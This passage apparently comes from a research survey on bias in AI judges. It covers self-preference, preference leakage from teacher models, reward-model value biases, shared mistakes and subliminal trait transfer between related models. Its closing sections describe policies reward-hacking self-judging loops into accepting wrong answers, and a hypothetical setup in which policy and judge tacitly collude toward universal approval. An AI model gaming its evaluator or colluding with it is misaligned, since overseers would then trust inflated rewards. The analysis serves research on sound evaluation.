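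Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no family preference in scores for health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each question, they measured how far a judge's score for one answer was from its average for all three answers. They then subtracted the same measure for human raters, to remove real differences in quality, and for the other judges. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations, less than half of GPT-5's preference in the complaint study. They also found no sign of a real effect (p ≥ 0.58) in a permutation test, which compares a result with those from randomly shuffled data.

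This null result covers few families, since only two of the three models that wrote the answers also served as judges. The judges' scores on this benchmark were also noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.18 between judges. Noise makes a small preference harder to detect, but a bias as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol's would probably have been visible. The study is therefore good evidence that family preference is sometimes weak.

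Koyama and colleagues collected nearly 1.3 million scores, far more than the other studies, by having twelve models that can read images caption 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's generosity and each writer's quality, all twelve models favoured their own captions. This method shows the direction of the bias better than its size because it divides by the spread of the judges' scores, so a small difference looks large when the other judges nearly agree. Models in some families, including the open LLaVA family, also favoured one another's captions.

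### Why judges favour related models

If a judge favours its own text because it recognises it, the bias should grow when every answer is labelled with the model that wrote it. Ansari and colleagues tested this on 200 of their questions. The average bias was 1.24 places without labels and fell slightly, to 1.15, with them.

Judges' recognition of their own text could still contribute to the bias. A judge might identify its own text by style, in which case a label would add no information. The label might also have made some judges more careful to appear fair. But self-recognition cannot explain Awuni and colleagues' results, because none of their judges scored its own answers.

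A second explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable it finds a text. The usual measure, *perplexity*, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a familiar text has a low perplexity. Awuni and colleagues' judges gave each token an average log-probability of −0.69 in text by relatives and −1.38 in other text, which correspond to perplexities of

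$$e^{0.69} \approx 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{1.38} \approx 4.$$

This would be expected if related models learned from similar data, because a model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and related models would assign high probability to the same tokens. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, who found that AI judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do.

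Familiarity seems to account for much of the family preference. In Awuni and colleagues' statistical model, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%, but only by about 12% once they controlled for predictability. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because clear writing may be both easier to predict and better. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. They suggest an experiment that varies a text's predictability while keeping its quality the same. If familiarity is the cause, a single policy's answers will receive different bonuses, so subtracting the group's average reward during training won't cancel them.

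The remaining explanation is shared taste, meaning that judges reward certain features of a text whoever wrote it. Length may be one of these features. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, but GPT-5 gave longer replies lower scores in the complaint study, so the preference isn't universal. Awuni and colleagues found that overall similarity in style and meaning did not predict a judge's choices, although their measure did not cover details such as the use of lists.

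Mukherjee and colleagues found that model family didn't closely predict which judges scored alike. On their health questions, the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores each combined models from different developers. The only pair from the same family ranked fourth, still far above average. The researchers also compared five AI judges with three human raters on questions about daily life in eight Indian languages. For ratings of whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 both among AI judges and among people, but only 0.21 between an AI judge and a person.

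The self-preference delta doesn't capture preferences that all the judges share, because it subtracts the other judges' scores. A delta of zero could therefore mean that a judge is fair, or that every judge on the panel overrates the same kind of answer.

### What reduces the bias

Hiding the authors' names did not stop the medical judges from favouring themselves, and detailed instructions did not help much either. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five marking criteria and asked only for an overall ranking, the bias was 1.26 places, compared with 1.22 with the criteria. They also cite a 2026 study by Pombal, Rei and Martins, which found that self-preference persisted when judges used lists of yes-or-no criteria, even when the criteria were meant to be fully objective.

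Criteria may improve judges' accuracy more than they reduce family preference. When Mukherjee and colleagues' judges checked whether an answer met verifiable requirements, their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other. On the two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

A panel with judges from several model families dilutes the bias of any one judge. If one of four judges comes from the same family as the policy and favours it by 6.7 points, the panel's average rises by about 1.7 points. If the panel compares outputs from several families and includes a judge from each, the biases partly cancel. When a single policy is being trained, there are no outputs from other families to offset the bias, so the developer would do better to exclude judges from the policy's own family.

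Stahl and colleagues found that a panel of three judges was slightly more accurate than any of its members. The panel's majority vote had a correlation of 0.38 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.34 to 0.36 for the individual judges. Koyama and colleagues chose and weighted their judges by how well the combination predicted human ratings. They report that this reduced bias towards particular models without reducing accuracy.

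Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of different sizes with the average of two human raters. The correlations given here are converted from the angles they report. For acceptable language, one judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the human average, and a panel of five had about 0.38. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.40, below the 0.43 of a single human rater. For verifiable requirements, two judges were enough to do better than one human.

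Another option is scorers fitted to human ratings, which Stahl and colleagues used as the reward in training. They built their scorers on a small network that doesn't write text, so the scorers had no outputs of their own to favour. The scorers' overall rating correlated at 0.43 with new human ratings, compared with 0.38 for the panel of much larger judges. To fit the scorers, the researchers needed 1,920 human-rated examples, all feedback on short stories, and they don't know how well the scorers would work on other kinds of writing.

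## Judges and training data from the same model family

Excluding judges from the policy's own family may not be enough to prevent bias, because the policy may have been trained on answers from a model related to the judge. Developers often train a new model on a stronger model's answers, then use a strong model to assess the result. If the two strong models are related, the new model may have picked up traits that the judge scores highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name.

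Here, the teacher is the model that writes the training answers, and the student is the model that learns from them. Li and colleagues describe three ways a judge can be related to the teacher. The two may be the same model. One may have inherited from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other's weights or trained it on the other's outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT, and share much of their design and training data.

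### Measuring leakage

The students were Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Li and colleagues used versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have exposed them to another company's model. Three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each student to imitate each teacher's answers. The teachers then served as judges and compared the students' answers to 500 hard questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

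Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when model $j$ is the judge. For two teachers, A and B, the *preference leakage score* is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(A,A)-M_A}{M_A}+\frac{W(B,B)-M_B}{M_B}\right],$$

where $M_A$ is the average of $W(A,A)$ and $W(A,B)$, and $M_B$ is the average of $W(B,B)$ and $W(B,A)$. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini's student 44.9%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o's 36.8%. The averages are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's, so the score is

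$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right]\approx 18.4\%.$$

When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{W(A,A)-W(A,B)}{4M_A(1-M_A)}.$$

When students are evenly matched, the denominator is about 1, so the score is roughly the change in a student's win rate when the other judge takes over, here 18.3 percentage points. Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality can't produce this gap by itself. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. Li and colleagues asked three people to compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its own students the most, and Llama favoured its own the least, relative to the majority verdicts of those three people.

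| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The bias is large in every comparison that involves Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its average bias scores were 10% to 15% against GPT-4o and Gemini but −3.5% and 0.9% against Llama. They suggest that a teacher with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy. The Arena-Hard scores are sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions raised Mistral's score in the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison from 28.7% to 38.7%, while its AlpacaEval score fell only from 18.4% to 16.5%.

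Li and colleagues varied the relationship between judge and teacher for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, with Mistral as the student:

| Relationship | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
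| Same family, distant versions | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student from the main experiment became the teacher of a new Mistral model. The new model was never trained on the judge's own text, yet most of the bias remained. In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were still the teachers, but GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced them as judges. The bias score dropped to 2.8% when the judges were the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These judges were also weaker, so noisier verdicts may explain part of the drop.

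The bias appears even when only part of the student's training data comes from the judge's relative. Li and colleagues replaced between 30% and 90% of the teacher's answers with text by people or by a mixture of other models. The bias grew with the teacher's share of the data, and they found no level below which it disappeared. Smaller students tended to show more bias, perhaps because they mostly learn surface features that recur in every answer. The average bias score was 35.4% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights and 27.9% for one with 14 billion.

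### Why leakage is harder to detect than self-preference

The organiser of a ranking can avoid self-preference by leaving out the judge's own answers. This doesn't prevent leakage, in which the judge favours answers from student models trained on data from its model family. Most developers don't disclose their training data.

Li and colleagues found a few documented cases in which GPT-4 judged rankings that included Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models trained on answers from GPT models. Three sizes of Vicuna ranked 1.33 places higher on average in AlpacaEval than in LMArena, which ranks models by human votes. The version of GPT-4 that judged AlpacaEval ranked one place higher there. Differences this small, among four models, are only weak evidence of a practical effect.

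Li and colleagues found that judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. When asked whether one of their students had written an answer, the three judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better at picking their student's answer out of a pair. But BERT, a much smaller language model trained on labelled examples, could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. The labelled examples gave BERT an advantage over the judges, but its accuracy shows that the judges had left identifiable traces in their students' answers.

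Some of those traces influence the verdict. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing either the style or the formatting lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but changing the wording made almost no difference. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming, where several answers may be acceptable and the judge can choose between them on style.

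To test possible remedies, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student than wrongly preferred the other model. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 after a warning to be impartial, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Estimating the judge's bias on similar examples and correcting for it reduced the difference to 7.3. Applying a single correction to all questions raised it to 20.7.

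### When a biased score changes the policy

The leakage score describes how judges treat finished students. In reinforcement learning, the effect of a bias depends on how it varies among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes four answers that deserve 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, and subtracting it gives the advantages in the third column:

| Answer | Fair score | Advantage | Advantage if every answer gains 0.1 | Advantage if only answer 2 gains 0.3 |
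|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.100 | −0.100 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.025 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.300 | +0.300 | +0.225 |

The extra 0.1 for every answer cancels out. Suppose instead that the judge adds 0.3 only to the second answer because it is written in the judge's house style. The average becomes 0.575, and the second answer's advantage moves from −0.1 to +0.125. Training then reinforces the second answer, which would be below average without the bonus. It also reinforces the better third answer less than before, although that answer's score hasn't changed.

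In general, a bonus $b_i$ changes an answer's advantage by $b_i-\bar b$, where $\bar b$ is the average bonus in the group. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers use the house style and each gets a bonus $b$, the average pressure towards that style is proportional to

$$b\,p(1-p),$$

by the same reasoning that gave the pressure on a critic to attack. The pressure is strongest when half the answers use the style, and it vanishes once they all do. By then the judge's bias no longer affects the advantages, but the policy has already adopted the style.

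Dividing advantages by the standard deviation can make a tiny bias matter. If four answers all deserve 0.5 and one receives a bonus, its standardised advantage is about +1.73 whether the bonus is 0.3 or 0.01. Real differences in quality dominate a bonus of 0.01, but when the judge would otherwise score the answers equally, that bonus can determine the whole update.

Uniform leniency becomes a problem when a developer compares scores between models or against a fixed threshold. Suppose the developer trains on answers that score at least 0.7. With fair scores, only the fourth answer qualifies, but adding 0.1 to every score means the third does too. The same bonus would lift the third answer above a rival model's answer that deserves 0.65. A reward model trained on that comparison may learn to favour whatever features distinguish the policy's model family. It could then prefer some of the policy's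 answers over others because they show more of those features, even though the original bonus was the same for every answer.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing such feedback in an experiment with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The students first learned from human-written examples. They then wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the judges' text. The advantage formula may explain the lower score, since the judges could reward their own style only to the extent that it appeared in one of the student's answers and not the other. A reinforcement learning run, which keeps sampling new answers from the updated policy, might produce more leakage.

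### Values a reward model inherits

A reward model can have a family bias even if people supplied all of its preference data. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, and it retains some of that model's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

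Across 54 versions of the questions, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models themselves. If we treat Llama as a version of Gemma after further training, the reward that would produce the change is, apart from its scale and a constant for each question,

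$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability a model gives to answer $y$ to question $x$. This makes rare words look too important, so the researchers weighted each value by how likely the two models were to use the word. In one comparison of small models, "Freedom" had the highest value of more than 85,000 tokens, and only a formatting symbol ranked below "Love". "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

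They then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from the others after that many. A published pair of Llama and Gemma models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

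This bias may not cancel out when the policy's answers are compared with one another. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad, some answers may emphasise the career and others the family left behind, and a Llama-based reward model might give the career-focused answers extra reward. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models and mostly tested one-word answers, so the size of this effect is unknown. A policy with the same base model may also produce more career-focused answers from the start.

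### Mistakes in common

Related models can also share blind spots, so a judge may accept mistakes it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar models' mistakes are. The measure adjusts for accuracy because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated.

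Their measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), applies to multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement we would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy. If every question has $n$ options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, then

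$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

The second term is the chance that both models are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely.

To see what this means for judging, suppose a policy and a judge each answer 100 questions with four options and get 80 right. They are both right on 74 questions and both wrong on 14, and on 11 of those 14 they choose the same wrong option. They agree on 85 questions in all. Chance alone would give an agreement of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2/3\approx0.653$, so

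$$\kappa_p=\frac{0.85-0.653}{1-0.653}\approx0.57.$$

If the judge approves whatever matches its own answer, it will accept 11 of the policy's 20 wrong answers. An unrelated judge with the same accuracy would accept only one or two. A developer who knew only that each judge scored 80% would have no reason to prefer the unrelated one.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly, without showing the judges the solutions. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen 2.5 72B, for instance, judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But the small Qwen model had got 41% of the multiple-choice questions right, and Llama 51%.

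The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models averaged 0.84. Much of this reflected accuracy, since capable judges resemble capable models. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the favourable scores. A direct test would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

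Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been trained for the task. Across twelve pairs of models and fifteen tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. They improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the initial difference in accuracy.

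Choosing a judge from another developer may not avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study dates from early 2025, so it can't show whether the trend has continued since.

### Traits hidden in meaningless text

Related models may also pass on preferences through text unrelated to those preferences. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small Qwen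 model.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights instead of all the original ones. If that is right, the risk depends on the training method as well as on the models. The paper notes that OpenAI doesn't publish details of the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used, so outsiders can't easily check whether the explanation covers the GPT results.

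A judge doesn't write the policy's training text, so its hidden preferences would have to pass through its choices. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The researchers measured how probable the judge found each list $c$ after being told to love a certain animal, and how probable it found the list without that instruction:

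$$\Delta s(c)=\log P(c\mid\text{animal lover})-\log P(c\mid\text{neutral}).$$

They labelled the list with the highest difference as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trained one copy of the student on these labels and another on the reversed labels. With DPO, the first copy was more likely than the second to choose the judge's animal on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no difference. Training by imitating only the selected lists gave 70%, 96% and 84%, but it shifted preferences for cats and lions much less than DPO did.

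A second round of training, using new lists from the trained students, strengthened the effect for all three animals when the students imitated the lists but weakened it for all three when they were trained with DPO. This is therefore not good evidence that hidden preferences must grow over repeated rounds.

The effect didn't appear when the judge had to state its choice. Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences". The student trained on the judge's choices was more likely to name the judge's animal than the student trained on the reversed choices on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The effect was therefore in the wrong direction for all three animals. A judge that had first been fine-tuned to have the preference did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

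Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, moved the test to reinforcement learning. Their students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers per prompt. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge gave it. For every run, the researchers trained another student under a judge that preferred a different animal, then compared the two students.

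They ran this comparison in 46 valid combinations of model, type of text, type of judge and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the students' preferences differed in the direction of their judges' after 80 updates, with an expected false-discovery rate of 5%. The effects were small, with a mid-range result changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers examined the students' sampled answers in twelve combinations and found changes in only two, which could easily be chance given the number of tests.

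The advantages explain how a preference for elephants can pass through invented words. Let $B$ measure how much more readily the student names elephants than tigers. To a first approximation, one update changes it by

$$\Delta B\approx\eta\sum_i A_i k_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $A_i$ is the advantage of list $i$, and $k_i$ measures how much making that list more likely also makes the student favour elephants. The trait passes on if the judge's preference raises the advantages of lists with a positive $k_i$. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal shifted the judge towards larger or smaller ones.

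Kim and Choi checked this explanation by training both students on the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges. The students still learned the format and changed about as much overall, but in both combinations tested, their animal preferences no longer diverged toward those of their respective judges.

The effect seems to require a judge and student that are very closely related. No combination with a judge from the other model family met the researchers' standard for a transferred trait. Neither did any of the 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion weights, even when judge and student came from the same family. These judges' favourite animals also affected their scores, but the judges favoured different lists, and reinforcing those lists did little to change the student's preference. Changing the judge is therefore a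 more promising defence against this hidden channel than against shared mistakes, which Goel and colleagues found even among models from different developers.

Kim and Choi also gave judges preferences that a developer would care more about, such as a liking for rude or harsh answers. Six of twelve combinations showed an effect at the end of training, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference. When the effect extended to how students chose to describe themselves, it shifted those choices by at most one percentage point. These rewards came from a judge's internal probabilities, whereas most AI judges write out a verdict or a score. Magistrali and colleagues' written verdicts failed to pass on the judge's hidden preference, which suggests that written judgments transmit less of it.

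## One model as both policy and judge

If one model serves as both policy and judge, the developer needs no outside judge, and a model that gets better at judging could improve its own next round of training. But because the same model does both, it may also approve the mistakes it tends to make.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues worried in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that human ratings limit how good a model can become, and that a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy does. They therefore trained one model, based on Meta's Llama 2 70B, to write answers and grade them.

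The model first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier version of the model had written the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. Each round of self-rewarding then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
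3. It scores each answer three times, from 0 to 5, on qualities such as relevance and clarity, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO makes the first answer in each pair more likely and the second less likely.

The updated model then starts the next round.

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds, with these results:

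| Measure | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics questions answered correctly | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Hard science questions answered correctly | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The large gains are in another AI judge's ratings, while scores on questions with known answers fell slightly. The model's answers more than doubled in average length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped them win. Human raters also preferred the later models, but they judged answers to only 50 prompts, and they were the researchers themselves, though they didn't know which model had written each answer.

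Most of the improvement in judging came from training on grading examples based on human data. Before this training, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 points. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't measure whether the model could spot the faults in its own later answers. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could happen in their loop.

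### Rewarding the most common answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler kind of self-reward on mathematics and checked the results against hidden answers. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each question 32 times. Every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

Training on this self-assigned reward works when the most common answer is right. On two of three training sets, the policy roughly matched the peak accuracy of a policy trained with a verifiable reward, and on all three its peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy. But on the hardest set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the self-assigned reward jumped. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

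The judge here is a majority vote over the policy's own answers. If the policy answers 40 to every question, its answers always match the majority, so it earns the maximum reward on every question, including those where 40 is absurd.

A single question shows how the process starts. In the earlier counting problem, the policy answered 40 three times and 30 five times. The majority vote picks 30, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.375 and each right one −0.625. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a smoother version, in which the reward for answer $i$ is $p_i$, the probability that another sample agrees with it. Its advantage is

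$$A_i = p_i - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

With probabilities of 0.625 for 30 and 0.375 for 40, the sum is about 0.53, so the advantages are +0.09 for 30 and −0.16 for 40. The wrong answer, 30, becomes more common, which raises its reward and makes it more common still.

Encouraging the policy to try varied answers doesn't solve this. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority. In their test on competition mathematics, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right. But any single sample was less likely to be right than without the bonus, because the policy no longer concentrated on its majority answer.

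Other ways of rewarding a model's confidence have the same weakness. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on agreement between samples with rewards based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own text. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tested. They argue that all these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps only where its confidence matches its accuracy. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, also uses the model's log-probability for an answer as the reward, so its analysis doesn't directly cover a judge that reads an answer and returns a verdict.

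When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the starting model and used them as fixed labels throughout training, the policy reached similar accuracy and training was much more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports that separating the reward from the current policy reduces collapse. Fixed labels can still be wrong, but the policy can't change them by changing its answers.

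Training on very few questions also avoided the collapse. On a set of 30 competition problems, Shafayat and colleagues' policy soon settled on one answer for each problem. All the advantages were then zero, so training effectively stopped before the policy began giving the same answer to every problem.

### Asking the policy whether it is right

A judge that reads the solution might notice errors that a majority vote would miss. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school mathematics problems and then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "Yes". The judge used the policy's current weights, so it changed after every update.

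Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a verifiable reward. When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to write formulaic solutions, in which it repeated the final answer or declared it the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with statements in a questionnaire regardless of their content.

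The judge's changing weights were probably not the main cause of the collapse. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing judge, and accuracy also peaked and then declined under two frozen judges from other model families. Averaging the changing judge's scores with those of three frozen models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

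Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, separated changes in the answers from changes in the judge. In a training loop similar to Yuan and colleagues', a Qwen3-4B model accepted or rejected its own answers to school mathematics questions and was trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

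If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones, the overall acceptance rate is

$$p = at + (1-a)f.$$

Before training, the acceptance rate was $0.209\times0.964 + 0.791\times0.651\approx0.716$, so most accepted answers were wrong. Because $p$ can't exceed 1, the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed $1-a$, so a policy that makes few mistakes can inflate its reward only slightly.

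Zhou then had the starting judge, with its weights frozen, assess wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The judge was the same both times, so the policy's wrong answers had become more convincing. When correct answers earned the reward instead, the judge's inflation stayed flat and accuracy rose slightly.

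The new errors also got past other judges, because the reward hacking exploited blind spots that models share. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. Using the panel as the training reward made the problem worse. A larger Qwen judge not used in training then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

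The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Zhou limited the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the policy could reason at length, it got about 84% of a related set of questions right, and the gap after training was only 9 points. When a Gemma model played both roles, the reward became inflated in three of five runs. A self-judging loop can therefore work for a while, or in some runs, without being reliable.

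### If approval pays the judge

In the loops run by Yuan, by Rentschler and Roberts, and by Zhou, training rewards the model for writing answers that score highly, but not for giving high scores. The judge changes only because it shares weights with the policy. A more dangerous design would train both roles and reward both whenever the judge approves an answer.

The acceptance rate $p$ is then the average reward for both. Its rates of change are

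$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=a,\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial f}=1-a,\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}=t-f.$$

Accepting more wrong answers raises the reward whenever the policy makes any mistakes. Once the judge accepts everything, $t=f=1$, and making the policy more accurate no longer raises the reward.

Suppose the policy is right 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

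| Situation | Reward when the judge is paid for approving | Judge's reward when paid for correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Policy becomes perfect, judge stays the same | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge approves everything, policy stays the same | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If approval earns a reward, universal approval is better for both roles than a perfect policy, and easier to learn. Suppose the judge gets 1 for approving and 0 for rejecting, and it reads one wrong answer eight times and approves it six times. The average reward is 0.75, so the approvals have an advantage of +0.25 and the rejections −0.75. The calculation would be the same for a right answer, because the judge's reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

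Giving each role credit only for its own reward keeps a debater attacking its opponent even when the two share weights. It doesn't help here because the policy and the judge get the same reward, so they would tacitly collude. The policy would learn to produce whichever wrong answers the judge approved first, until training stalled at a perfect score.

### Giving the judge its own target

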